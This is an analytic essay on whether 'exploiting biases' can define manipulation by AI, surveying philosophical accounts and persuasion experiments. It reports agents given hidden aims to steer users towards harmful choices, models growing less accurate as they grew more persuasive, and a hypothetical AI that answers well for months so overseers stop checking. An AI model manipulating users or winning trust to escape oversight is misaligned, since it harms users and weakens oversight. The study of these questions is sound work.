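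A penalty on rhetoric would also do little to stop an AI from promoting a conspiracy theory, because the AI could use false or selective facts without stories or sympathy and keep its whole reward. Telling the AI to be truthful made it less able to mislead people without making it less able to correct false beliefs. A penalty on rhetoric could hardly do the same when misleading and correcting people depend on the same method.

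Penalising these techniques would do more harm where a truth is difficult to imagine. At first, the student who denies that the table pushes back needs a way to picture a solid object pushing, not more evidence that it does. The spring and the flexible board give her that picture. If a developer penalised analogies because they appeal to intuition, the AI could still state the law of forces correctly, but the student has already misunderstood that statement.

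### Being convinced and being able to answer new questions

The studies of conspiracy theories measured how strongly people believed something, but teachers usually also want students to understand why it is true. A student who trusts her teacher can be completely convinced that a table pushes up on a book and still have no idea whether a wall pushes back when she leans on it. If she understands why the table pushes, she can work out the answer for the wall.

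Researchers can test for this by asking questions that the explanation did not answer. In Muller and colleagues' physics test, the videos directly stated the answers to 12 of the 26 questions, and the other 14 required students to apply the principles to new situations. Brown and Clement used new problems as well as the one about the table. In *Comprehension and learning from refutation and expository texts* (2011), undergraduates who read a refutation about energy showed more learning on a later test than those who read an ordinary text.

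The closest equivalent in the conspiracy research is a test of how people respond to a later event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. Compared with the others, people who had discussed their earlier theory with the AI had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the new case. But in the Kirk experiment, the conversations made no measurable difference to what people later believed about a shooting at a Michigan church.

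Even a clear effect on later beliefs would not prove that people had learned to judge evidence better. Someone who became suspicious of every conspiracy theory would be right about most false ones but wrong about real ones such as Watergate. Conversely, in the first study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who heard arguments for one theory also became more inclined to believe others that the AI had not discussed. To find out whether people's understanding had improved, researchers would have to test whether people could tell real conspiracies from imaginary ones.

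People's impressions are a poor substitute for such a test. In the same study, people who heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger, and said they had learned more new information, than people who heard it argue against one. A developer who rewards an AI for explanations that users find convincing and informative could therefore end up rewarding it for misleading them.

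## Can "exploiting a bias" be defined so that only manipulation counts?

A teacher who compares a table to a spring and an advertiser who compares a menthol cigarette to mountain air both rely on their audience's intuitions. If both exploit a bias, then by this definition the teacher is manipulating her student too. If only the advertiser does, there must be some difference between the two cases. The obvious candidate is the accuracy of the comparison, since a table does push back like a spring, while smoke is nothing like mountain air.

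If "bias" means any heuristic, then defining manipulation as exploiting biases also counts good teaching as manipulation. The definition can exclude good teaching by limiting "bias" to heuristics that lead the listener to a conclusion the evidence does not support, but then anyone applying it must first decide what the evidence supports.

Deciding which messages mislead settles nearly every case. Suppose an overseer reads 1,000 messages, of which 980 work partly through heuristics. Fifty are misleading, and 49 of those use a heuristic. A rule against heuristics flags 980 messages, a rule against misleading people flags 50, and a rule against using heuristics to mislead people flags 49. Once the overseer knows which messages mislead, asking about heuristics changes her verdict on one message in 1,000. The question also doesn't help her separate manipulation from honest error, because people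 who are honestly mistaken tell stories and repeat themselves too.

A defender might take a middle position and call a heuristic a bias if it usually goes wrong in a certain kind of situation. People who judge the danger of flying by the crashes they remember usually overestimate it, so an overseer could be wary of crash stories in any discussion of air travel without checking the figures herself. But someone must have checked the figures to know that the habit goes wrong there. Judging a risk by the cases one remembers also doesn't always lead to error. A patient who has heard only of successful operations may judge the risk better after hearing about one that failed.

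The definition would also miss tricks that rely on good habits. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes a swindler who claims to be a police officer trying to catch a dishonest bank teller. He asks his victim to withdraw her life savings, then disappears with the money. He relies on her habit of trusting police officers, which usually works well.

### Are heuristics errors?

A list of unreliable heuristics would require psychologists to agree on what counts as an error, and they have argued about this for decades. Kahneman and Tversky documented many apparent errors in the 1970s. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of these were not errors. He thought they had judged people by too narrow a reading of probability theory, and that some of the errors disappeared when people reasoned about counts. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that he had misrepresented their position and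 that people misjudge counts as well. For example, people who heard the lists of famous names misjudged whether the lists contained more men or more women.

Gigerenzer argues that a simple heuristic can work very well in the right environment. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, cites his work with Daniel Goldstein on the recognition heuristic, which favours whichever option a person has heard of. Relying on this heuristic is rational when recognition correlates with what the person is trying to judge. For instance, people hear more about large cities than small ones, so if someone recognises only one of two cities, that city is probably the larger.

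This heuristic can even do better than fuller knowledge. Suppose a quiz asks which of two cities is larger, choosing pairs at random from a list of 100. Anna has heard of 50 of them. When she recognises only one of the pair she picks it, and she is right 80% of the time. When she recognises both, what else she knows gets her to 60%, and when she recognises neither she guesses. About half the pairs contain exactly one city she knows, a quarter contain two and a quarter contain none, so her score is

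0.505 × 0.8 + 0.2475 × 0.6 + 0.2475 × 0.5 ≈ 68%.

Ben has heard of all 100 cities, so recognition never helps him choose. If the rest of his knowledge is no better than Anna's, he scores 60%.

Both sides accept that a heuristic can help in one setting and mislead in another, and this alone creates a problem for the criterion. They disagree about how often people go wrong and by what standard. A patient who changes her mind when the surgeon switches from survival rates to death rates has made an error if the standard is consistency, but she may have sensibly taken the wording as a hint if the standard is how well her habits serve her with ordinary speakers. Anyone who calls her response a bias has to choose between such standards first, and the wording of the message doesn't determine which one is right.

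### Seven proposed definitions

Philosophers have proposed other definitions of manipulation that might escape the dilemma. Some still refer to weaknesses or to processes outside conscious reasoning, while others refer to neither.

| Account | Manipulation is influence that... | Does it still depend on biases or something similar? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | deceives people or plays on a weakness | Yes |
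| Hidden influence | people do not notice and could not easily notice | Yes, in some versions |
| Bypassing reason | does not engage people's reasoning | Yes, if heuristics lie outside reason |
| Worse deliberation | uses nonrational means that make people deliberate worse | Partly |
| Tracking reasons | deliberately fails to follow people's reasons | No |
| Faulty mental states | aims at faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | No |
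| Carelessness | the speaker chooses without caring whether it reveals reasons | No |

### Weaknesses and hidden influences

Joel Rudinow gave one of the earliest such definitions in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he began with a list of deception, pressure and playing on a weakness, then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness he thinks will make his target unable to resist. Under this definition, a man manipulates his brother if he knows his brother can never refuse a dare and dares him to invest in a failing business. Anthropic's rule against techniques that exploit "psychological weaknesses or biases" is close to Rudinow's definition.

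But a doctor who explains risks to her patient in counts because he is bad with percentages also chooses her method to suit a weakness. Rudinow's defenders can say that she is making up for the weakness rather than playing on it. That is surely right, but we know it because the counts bring the patient closer to the correct answer. If she had used counts to make a rare side effect sound common, she would have been playing on the same weakness.

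Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which covertly subverts a person's power to make decisions. This definition fits many effects that psychologists study, since people rarely notice that a frame has influenced them. It also explains why victims of manipulation often feel foolish when they find out. But biases still have some role in it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* describes online manipulation as covert influence that works by targeting and exploiting people's "decision-making vulnerabilities".

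Klenk objects that many ordinary decisions come from processes that people do not notice, and most of those processes are harmless. The definition also misses manipulation that people can see. An estate agent may bake cookies before a viewing so that the house smells like a home, and the buyers may know why he did it and still be influenced. Klenk also raises the moral worry that if influence stops being manipulation once people can see it, the natural remedy is to train victims to spot it, when we might prefer to restrain the manipulator.

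It also matters what has to be hidden, which could be the speaker's goal, the psychological process or how the speaker produced the message. If it is the last of these, as Klenk points out, any AI-written text not labelled as such would be manipulative, including a correct recipe for bread.

Alan Strudler's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also describes, is more precise. He holds that manipulation occurs whenever a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". This covers the surgeon whose patient would ignore the survival rate if she knew why he had quoted it. It also covers a physics teacher who asks her class whether a heavy ball will land before a light one, lets them commit to the wrong answer, and then drops both. The surprise makes the lesson memorable, but only if the students don't expect it.

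The students would probably not mind learning afterwards what the teacher had done, while the patient might well be furious. Anthropic's warning sign, that a person would be upset on finding out, separates these cases better than concealment does. But the students don't mind partly because the balls really do land together. If the teacher had rigged the demonstration to teach them something false, they would be right to be angry.

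### Is reasoning with heuristics still reasoning?

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason covers too little if read literally. A loose reading would include even wearing a good suit to an interview. Klenk adds the example of testimony, since people usually accept what a trustworthy source tells them without consciously reasoning about it, and they learn much of what they know this way. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) avoids some of this trouble by treating manipulation as influence that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, although it says that no single definition exists. A doctor can respect that capacity while using a story, so whoever is judging still has to work out which stories are respectful.

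Some philosophers think the mistake is to treat heuristics as outside reason. An Oxford Uehiro Centre essay illustrates the usual view with two ways of getting a friend to save more for retirement. One could show her how compound interest builds up, or change the default option on her pension form and rely on her tendency to leave defaults alone. The essay describes the first as giving her reasons and the second as bypassing her reason.

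Levy rejects this contrast in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*. He argues that a well-designed nudge presents reasons to mental mechanisms whose job is to respond to reasons of that kind. The pension form might work this way. If a careful employer has already ticked a savings rate of 8%, a new employee who knows little about pensions can reasonably take the tick as advice. She responds to a reason, though she doesn't spell it out to herself. Levy concludes that refusing to nudge people can threaten their autonomy, since it withholds good reasons from them. He makes a similar argument in *Nudges in a post-truth world* about what he calls nudges to reason, which make people more responsive to genuine evidence.

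If Levy is right, we don't need a special exception to explain why the spring analogy isn't manipulation. The analogy gives the student a reason to believe that the table pushes back, and her intuition about springs best equips her to recognize that reason.

Critics reply that a mechanism can respond to reasons without the person having any say in it. Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, sets out the worry that a nudge undermines a person's ability to reason well by triggering a disposition to decide using a specific heuristic. Other philosophers have pointed out that arguments like Levy's might also justify some interventions in people's brains without their consent. If responding to a reason is all that matters, it is hard to see why a drug that made someone respond to it would be worse than a ticked box on a form.

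The critics have a point about autonomy, but Levy's argument still counts against the claim that heuristics always bypass reason. It is weaker as a way to rescue the criterion, because it depends on the qualifier "well designed". An employer who wants to keep his own contributions low could set the default at 2%, and the employee would follow it by the same mechanism, but she would be taking bad advice. Since the mechanism is the same in both cases, we can't tell which employer manipulated her without knowing something about pensions.

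### Making people reason worse

Jason Hanna (2015) makes the quality of the target's reasoning part of the definition. He suggests that at least some manipulation intentionally uses "nonrational means of influence" that make the target deliberate less well. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, quotes one of Hanna's clearest cases, in which someone chooses a tone of voice because she knows it will stop another person from thinking for herself. Under this definition, she is manipulating, but the teacher with the spring is not, since the spring helps the student think.

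But "for the worse" needs a standard, and what the evidence supported at the time is a better one than the truth. Before the 1980s, many doctors believed that stress caused stomach ulcers, most of which turned out to come from a bacterial infection or from painkillers. Suppose that a doctor in 1970 told a moving story about an overworked lawyer to persuade a patient who needed antibiotics to take a holiday instead. If the standard is the truth, the story made the patient deliberate worse and the doctor counts as a manipulator, though nobody would call him one. The evidence standard avoids this result, but an overseer who uses it must know the evidence.

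Hanna's mention of nonrational means slightly narrows the definition by excluding, for example, a speaker who confuses someone with a subtly invalid proof. That is a doubtful advantage, since a fraudster who uses a clever proof seems just as manipulative as one who uses a sad story.

Moti Gorin (2018) drops the restriction and defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", whether or not it bypasses or subverts anyone's rationality. He had already described cases in which people manipulate others with good arguments. One way to understand tracking is to ask what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different. A financial adviser who recommends a fund because it suits her client would have recommended another if the client had been older or poorer, whereas one who recommends it for the commission would have recommended it to every client.

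This is a promising way to question an AI as well as an adviser. An evaluator could change the patient's age or how common the disease is and see whether the advice changed. She would need to know which changes should affect the advice, but she might know that without knowing the right answer to the original question.

In Massimo Renzo's (2025) account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. A cafeteria manager who gets people to eat salad by putting it at eye level is an example of the second kind. People may have excellent reasons to eat salad, but they choose it because it is in front of them.

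Teachers often leave students believing the right thing for a partly wrong reason. Comparing electricity to water in a pipe helps beginners predict that a thinner wire of the same material will carry less current, although electrons do not behave much like water. Renzo can excuse a teacher who uses this comparison because she does not intend her students to fall short. In that case, her intention distinguishes her from a manipulator, and the heuristic that makes water easier to imagine than electrons is irrelevant.

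According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, these accounts face a further difficulty because there are many notions of a reason. A cancer patient who hopes both to live long and to see her daughter married next spring has reasons for surgery and for radiation. We can't tell whether a doctor who stresses five-year survival tracks her reasons until we know which reasons should count for more, and that may be up to her.

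### Leading people away from an ideal

Noggle compares manipulation to adjusting levers in someone's mind. The levers are for belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those that are relevant. Desires should fit what a person believes she has reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

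One of his examples shows that a true statement can be manipulative. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her about her job, hoping that she will be too anxious to resist his choice. What he says may be true and her anxiety may be reasonable, but neither has anything to do with the holidays. If they were deciding whether to buy a house, the same reminder would be helpful.

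The example shows that this definition can distinguish Jack from a helpful partner, and a misleading story from an accurate one, without referring to biases. But anyone applying it has to know what is true, what is relevant and which feelings are appropriate. Noggle acknowledges that no procedure settles what is relevant, a problem he notes has also troubled people working on AI. He also acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance.

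His solution is to use the manipulator's own standards. The test is whether the speaker was trying to produce feelings he thought were inappropriate, so we don't need to decide which feelings really are appropriate. This works well for lying, which depends on what the liar believes. It also excuses the doctor with the theory about stress, who was trying to give his patient a true belief.

The standard also excuses some much less sympathetic people. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fear may not be manipulating anyone, because he sincerely thinks the fear is justified. Werner finds this hard to believe and offers two further cases. In the first, a racist school principal speaks to a student with elaborate condescension so that she will fear his group and stop thinking clearly, which he sincerely considers the ideal state for her. The second is Egon, who believes that other people's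 minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. By this standard, Egon never manipulates anyone, even though he lies, threatens and plays on people's feelings all day.

Using the listener's standards would handle Egon's case, but Noggle objects that a speaker who didn't know those standards could never tell whether he was manipulating. Objective standards, which some philosophers prefer, would also handle the case, but they again raise the question of who decides what is relevant.

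Noggle's later version (2025) defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or an akratic choice (one made against one's own better judgement). Including akratic choices is meant to cover pressure, as when someone knows it is her turn to pick the restaurant but gives in to her partner's sulking. Critics doubt that pressure always works this way, since she might sensibly decide that a peaceful evening is worth more than the meal she wanted. On this account a bias can cause a mistake, but finding a bias does not establish that a mistake was made.

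### Not caring whether people see the reasons

A website can test two designs automatically and keep whichever sells more. The winning design may trick customers or wear them down without anyone having intended to lead them away from any ideal. Klenk uses cases like this to argue that manipulators are defined by what they fail to care about. They want their influence to be effective, but they do not choose their method in order to reveal reasons to the other person.

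Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* turns the idea into two conditions. First, the speaker would have chosen a different method if the chosen one had not revealed reasons to the listener. Second, the chosen method would reveal reasons. Someone who violates either condition manipulates. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to act, think or feel as their reasons support, and to do so because they recognise those reasons. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this, as arguments can, so Klenk does not object to a teacher who tells stories.

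Read literally, the conditions are too strict. A lecturer may believe that a plain statement of Newton's first law will help his students see why the book keeps moving. If it leaves them as confused as before, his method has not revealed reasons to them, and he hasn't chosen a different one. The conditions would then count his poor teaching as manipulation. Klenk's general description avoids this result because it concerns what the speaker cares about, and the lecturer cares about helping his students understand.

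A harder case is a tutor who uses the spring and the flexible board only because they earn her high ratings. She would use a misleading analogy just as readily if students liked it better. On Klenk's account she is a manipulator, and that may be a fair judgement of her character. But her students understand the table as well as they would if a conscientious colleague gave the same lesson word for word. An overseer who wanted to protect students from bad explanations would have no reason to stop her from giving this one.

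The account has one clear advantage for judging AI systems: it does not require them to have intentions. Klenk suggests looking at the function of a method instead. A system that recommends videos to keep people watching functions manipulatively, since its recommendations do not have the function of showing them reasons. By the same logic, a chatbot whose developer trained it only to win approval might count as manipulative even when its answers are excellent. An overseer can learn something useful about the training from this, but not which answers to reject.

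Klenk similarly doubts that anyone could reliably classify a sentence like "You promised to give it to me!" without knowing why the speaker said it. The sentence can be part of a guilt trip or of a friendly conversation.

### One mark among several

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". People associate it with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, interference with reasoning and playing on nonrational impulses, but none of these is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, compare such concepts to that of a mountain, which geologists and climbers use even though nobody can say exactly how high a hill must be to count as one.

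Shlomo Cohen's account (2025) is the most developed of this kind. He argues that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. How well that picture fits depends, among other features, on whether the speaker means to influence someone in this way, whether he exploits psychological vulnerabilities, how open he is, whether the effects are unwelcome, and how far his conduct departs from what people expect in the situation. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and most of them come in degrees.

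A defender of the bias criterion can therefore reasonably fall back on the claim that exploiting a bias is one sign of manipulation, though not its definition. Counterexamples that refute the definition weaken this claim much less, just as a symptom can help doctors diagnose a disease even though other conditions share it.

A symptom is useful, though, only if it is more common among the ill than the healthy. Take again the invented model that gives 20 manipulative answers in 1,000. Suppose that 18 of the 20 work through some heuristic, and so do 784 of the 980 honest ones. An overseer who looks only at answers that work through the heuristic still has 802 to check, and 2.2% of them are manipulative, compared with 2% of all answers. Now suppose that 12 of the 20 manipulative answers leave out the figure that the user asked about, and so do 20 of the honest ones. Of the 32 answers with this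 fault, 12 are manipulative, or about 38%.

The same dilemma applies to "exploiting a vulnerability" as a mark of manipulation. If the phrase means using a heuristic, the mark is almost no evidence of manipulation. If it means using a heuristic to lead someone astray, the mark is strong evidence, but the overseer has to work out whether the answer leads anyone astray before she can say the mark is present.

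Adding more marks of the first kind may not help. If three independent marks each doubled the odds of manipulation, finding all three would multiply the odds by eight. But a patient's story usually contains vivid detail, familiar words and an appeal to feeling together. If the three always occur together, finding all of them only doubles the odds, and a checklist that counts them separately will make an honest story look far more suspicious than it should.

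Klenk identifies another danger in some AI safety work, which defines manipulation as trickery, pressure or bypassing reason. If any one of these is enough, the definition produces the false positives of all three. Treating them as family resemblances avoids this, because no single one is then sufficient, but someone still has to decide how many are enough.

Cohen accepts that there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence. He also thinks that much manipulation is harmless, such as quietly putting an insecure guest at ease. A yes-or-no test can still divide a continuum, as a legal voting age does, but the line has to come from weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of misses, not from the concept of manipulation. The line would also be hard to defend to someone whose message the test condemned, because two condemned messages might have no fault in common.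 Jongepier and Klenk make the related point that if no feature is common to all manipulation, there cannot be one moral reason against all of it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Anne Barnhill recommends a more modest procedure for many practical purposes. One identifies the feature that prompted the accusation of manipulation and asks whether influence of that sort is a problem, without settling whether it is manipulation. In the misleading message about Ruth, the problem is that the patient asked about her own chance of being ill and the message gave her the test's detection rate. An overseer can make that complaint without having a view on Ruth's story or the definition of manipulation.

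## Can people be manipulated without any bias being exploited?

The difficulties so far have mostly been cases where a bias-exploitation test wrongly counts honest teachers as manipulators because they rely on the same heuristics. The test also misses some manipulation if manipulators can succeed with people who are reasoning well. Philosophers have described several ways to do this, and experiments with AI suggest that some very effective methods of persuasion involve little more than facts.

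### Good reasons used for the wrong purpose

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that one person can manipulate another using only good reasons and sound arguments. He rejects the view that manipulators always bypass or subvert their victims' capacity to reason, and gives a counterexample to each of several readings of it.

Jones is running for president of the United States. He doubts that God exists, but he quotes Scripture to attract religious conservatives. His plan depends on the voters' reasoning, because they have to notice that he seems to share their beliefs and infer that they should vote for him. If manipulators always bypass reason, then Jones is not a manipulator.

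The bias criterion covers a case missed by the view that manipulators subvert reason by causing some state, such as panic, that stops it from working properly. Dr Rasmussin does not want to give a scarce treatment to a ninety-year-old patient who insists on having it. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, when he could have said that 90% do, and she turns it down. He has taken advantage of a framing effect that was there already, without causing any such state.

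The criterion does less well with Jacques, who believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him, hoping that he will kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over and kills himself. James has not exploited a cognitive bias or clouded his cousin's judgement. One could answer that he exploited a mistaken belief about what makes life worth living. On the widest reading, manipulators keep people from doing what they really have reason to do, whatever they believe.

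Gorin replies to that reading with a second election example. Candidate Green wants to be president only so that she can cut greenhouse gas emissions, and she knows she would lose if she openly made this her main policy. She asks polling experts what voters care about, adopts the most popular positions on everything else, argues for them persuasively and wins. She then cuts emissions aggressively, against the wishes of most people who voted for her. We can add that the popular policies were also the right ones, so her voters had good reasons to support them. Gorin still thinks she manipulated the voters, because she cared only whether her reasons would persuade them.

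Green's voters did lack an important fact, which was what she most wanted to do in office. A critic could say that she manipulated them by hiding it and not through her arguments. That would weaken the case that good reasons can themselves manipulate people. It would not support the bias criterion, because being unaware of a politician's private priorities is not a bias.

In another of Gorin's examples, a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months' time. To make himself believable, he spends those months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her all along, even though she had good reason to trust him and his advice served her well.

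Some readers will think the man was only preparing to manipulate his friend. Either way, examining his advice would reveal nothing wrong with it. An AI that answered accurately for months so that its overseers would stop checking its work would be just as hard to catch by examining its answers.

### Misleading people with true statements

A more common method is to give people good evidence but leave out other relevant evidence. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) imagine that Charles wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. Daphne has just seen that it is closed but wants him to believe it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this time, that the hours posted in the window include the current time, that it is a weekday, and that none of the regular customers he has met today mentioned a closure. All of this is true, and Charles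 concludes that the shop is open.

Mitchell and Douglas count this as rational persuasion. On their account, Daphne rationally persuades Charles if she intentionally changes his mind only by giving him reasons, and he changes it because he recognises those reasons. A reason must be a fact that really supports the conclusion, and the speaker must state it openly, which excludes lies and subliminal images. Daphne meets these requirements, even though Charles still walks to a closed shop.

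Psychologists call this use of true statements "paltering". It can mislead someone who handles the evidence perfectly. Suppose that a company has run ten trials of a headache drug. If the drug works, each trial has a 70% chance of a favourable result, and if it does not, each has a 30% chance. The company tells a doctor about four favourable trials, and she takes them to be the only ones. If she began by thinking that the drug was as likely to work as not, Bayes' theorem gives

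P(works | four favourable) = (0.5 × 0.7⁴) / (0.5 × 0.7⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴) ≈ 97%.

The other six trials were unfavourable. Had the company told her about all ten, she would have calculated

P(works | all ten) = (0.5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3⁶) / (0.5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7⁶) ≈ 16%.

The doctor reasons correctly both times. She could have reached 16% even after hearing about only four trials, if she had known that the company had run ten and would report every favourable one. She would then have inferred that the other six went badly. She was misled because she didn't know how the company chose its evidence.

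A definition of manipulation can cover this case without relying on biases. Google DeepMind's definition, for example, includes misrepresenting information as a separate way to manipulate. A judge could reasonably say that the company misrepresented its trials, and wouldn't need the definition's clause about heuristics and biases to call this manipulation.

Politicians have long selected their evidence to suit their listeners. Mitchell and Douglas discuss an example from the philosopher Claudia Mills, in which a politician visits a conservative neighbourhood with high unemployment and talks about jobs, and mentions his support for gay rights only to a gay and lesbian group. He hides from that group his plan to cut AIDS research, which he mentions only to people who want a smaller deficit. Mills finds this acceptable because nobody can cover every policy in one speech. Mitchell and Douglas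 reply that he is leaving out whatever would lose him votes, and that each audience may wrongly conclude that he has nothing important to say on the subjects he avoids.

They argue that such persuasion can be wrong, but being wrong does not by itself make it manipulative. They also think an acquaintance can be wrong to press even good advice on a woman deciding whether to have an abortion, and few people would call that manipulation. The politician is closer to the drug company, since both want listeners to draw a conclusion from an incomplete account. Mitchell and Douglas add that the internet makes it easier to reach the right audience for each message. A chatbot could go further and give every user a different selection of facts, in private conversations that nobody else can compare.

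### Are facts more persuasive than tactics?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on which methods make AI persuasive. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. For each conversation, they randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The most basic was only to be as persuasive as it could.

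With the basic instruction, the models moved people's opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. With an instruction to present facts and evidence, they moved opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more. Instructions to use two methods based on psychological research, moral reframing and deep canvassing, worked less well than the basic instruction. In moral reframing, the persuader links a position to the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the listener's views at length before arguing. An overseer who looked for appeals to people's values would therefore have been looking for one of the less persuasive methods.

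Conversations with more factual claims were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across the experimental conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the instructions rather than the number of claims directly, so some other feature of fact-heavy conversations may have contributed. Tailoring the conversation to personal information about the listener added only 0.43 points on average. This is somewhat reassuring about targeted messages, but the models tailored their arguments on a single issue, while the politician in the earlier example hides one issue behind another.

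An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with professionals', rated 81% of the claims accurate overall. But telling models to use facts made the most persuasive ones less accurate.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

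This version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. At roughly those rates, the instruction would roughly double the number of accurate claims a listener hears, from about 8 to about 16, and increase the number of inaccurate ones about fivefold, from about 2 to about 10.

Training could also make models more persuasive but less accurate. When the researchers used a second model to pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive, their open-source models became 2.32 points more persuasive, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than a version from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

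The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it did not become more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Costello and colleagues, however, found that telling an AI to be truthful made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. This may be because there are fewer true facts supporting a conspiracy theory than supporting either side of an ordinary political question.

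It is debatable whether an AI that persuades people with facts is manipulating them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. Fact-filled conversations look like persuasion by that standard. But the researchers had assigned each model its position, and it would presumably have collected facts for the opposite position just as readily. In that respect it resembles Candidate Green, and it might well be a manipulator under Gorin's own definition, on which manipulators deliberately fail to track reasons.

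### What happened when AI had to slow down

In a 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Forty-three of the debaters then returned to practise against the AI and study what it would have said in their place, but it beat them again, by 4.1 points.

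The AI usually replied within a second and averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the AI's advantage came from the volume of information it could deliver. The limits reduced listeners' ratings of the AI's arguments and of their own learning by more than their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood, which supports this inference. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. How often a speaker made inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the speaker had lied or made things up.

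But the limits on speed and length affected more than the number of claims, because short, slow messages also give readers more time to think of objections. The experiment therefore shows that speed and length mattered, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the information from the effect of the pressure of receiving it so fast.

Human persuaders who reported depending mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who depended on facts. Simon doubts that AI will have as much influence outside such experiments, since it first has to get people's attention, and the participants here were paid for theirs.

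### A hidden aim with and without tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI is better at steering people when it has a list of psychological tactics. Each of 233 people discussed three imaginary decisions with an agent based on GPT-4o. Some chose products such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to handle emotional problems such as a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones.

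One agent tried to help the user. A second had the hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

In the emotional decisions, people moved to a harmful option 12.8% of the time with the helpful agent, 42.3% with the agent that had only a hidden aim, and 41.5% with the agent that also had tactics. In the purchasing decisions, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative agent. The paper gives two figures for the helpful agent in these decisions, 28.3% and 35.8%, both much lower.

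The list of tactics did not noticeably increase harmful choices, but it may have made the agent easier to suspect. In comments on the conversations about purchases, 28.9% of people who had talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose agent had only a hidden aim. Most people in both groups still found their agent helpful.

The agent with only a hidden aim may still have exploited biases in this trial. Sabour and colleagues gave both manipulative agents information about each user's personality and told them to consider the related vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. Language models are also trained on a great deal of writing about persuasion, so the agent without the list could have come up with similar tactics. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the list. Still, it suggests that a developer cannot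 make an AI safe just by keeping such lists out of its instructions.

The researchers also counted the third agent's tactics and found that it seldom used the most recognisable ones. Guilt trips made up 2.4% of its replies about purchases and 5.1% of those about emotional problems, and appeals to urgency made up 3.0% and 0.3%. Fabricated information was also rare, at 3.9% and 1.9%. What the researchers call "pleasure induction" was much more common, at 29.8% and 45.8%. A judge who looked for guilt and urgency, two of the cues on Google DeepMind's list, would not have flagged most of these replies.

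### Does a flood of claims exploit a bias too?

A defender of the criterion can reply that presenting a large number of facts also works through a mental shortcut. Listeners can't check 37 claims in 15 minutes, so they may take the number of claims, or the amount of detail, as a sign that the case is strong. If so, the AI that beat the debaters did exploit a bias.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility and two others: each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Their data cannot show which explanation is right.

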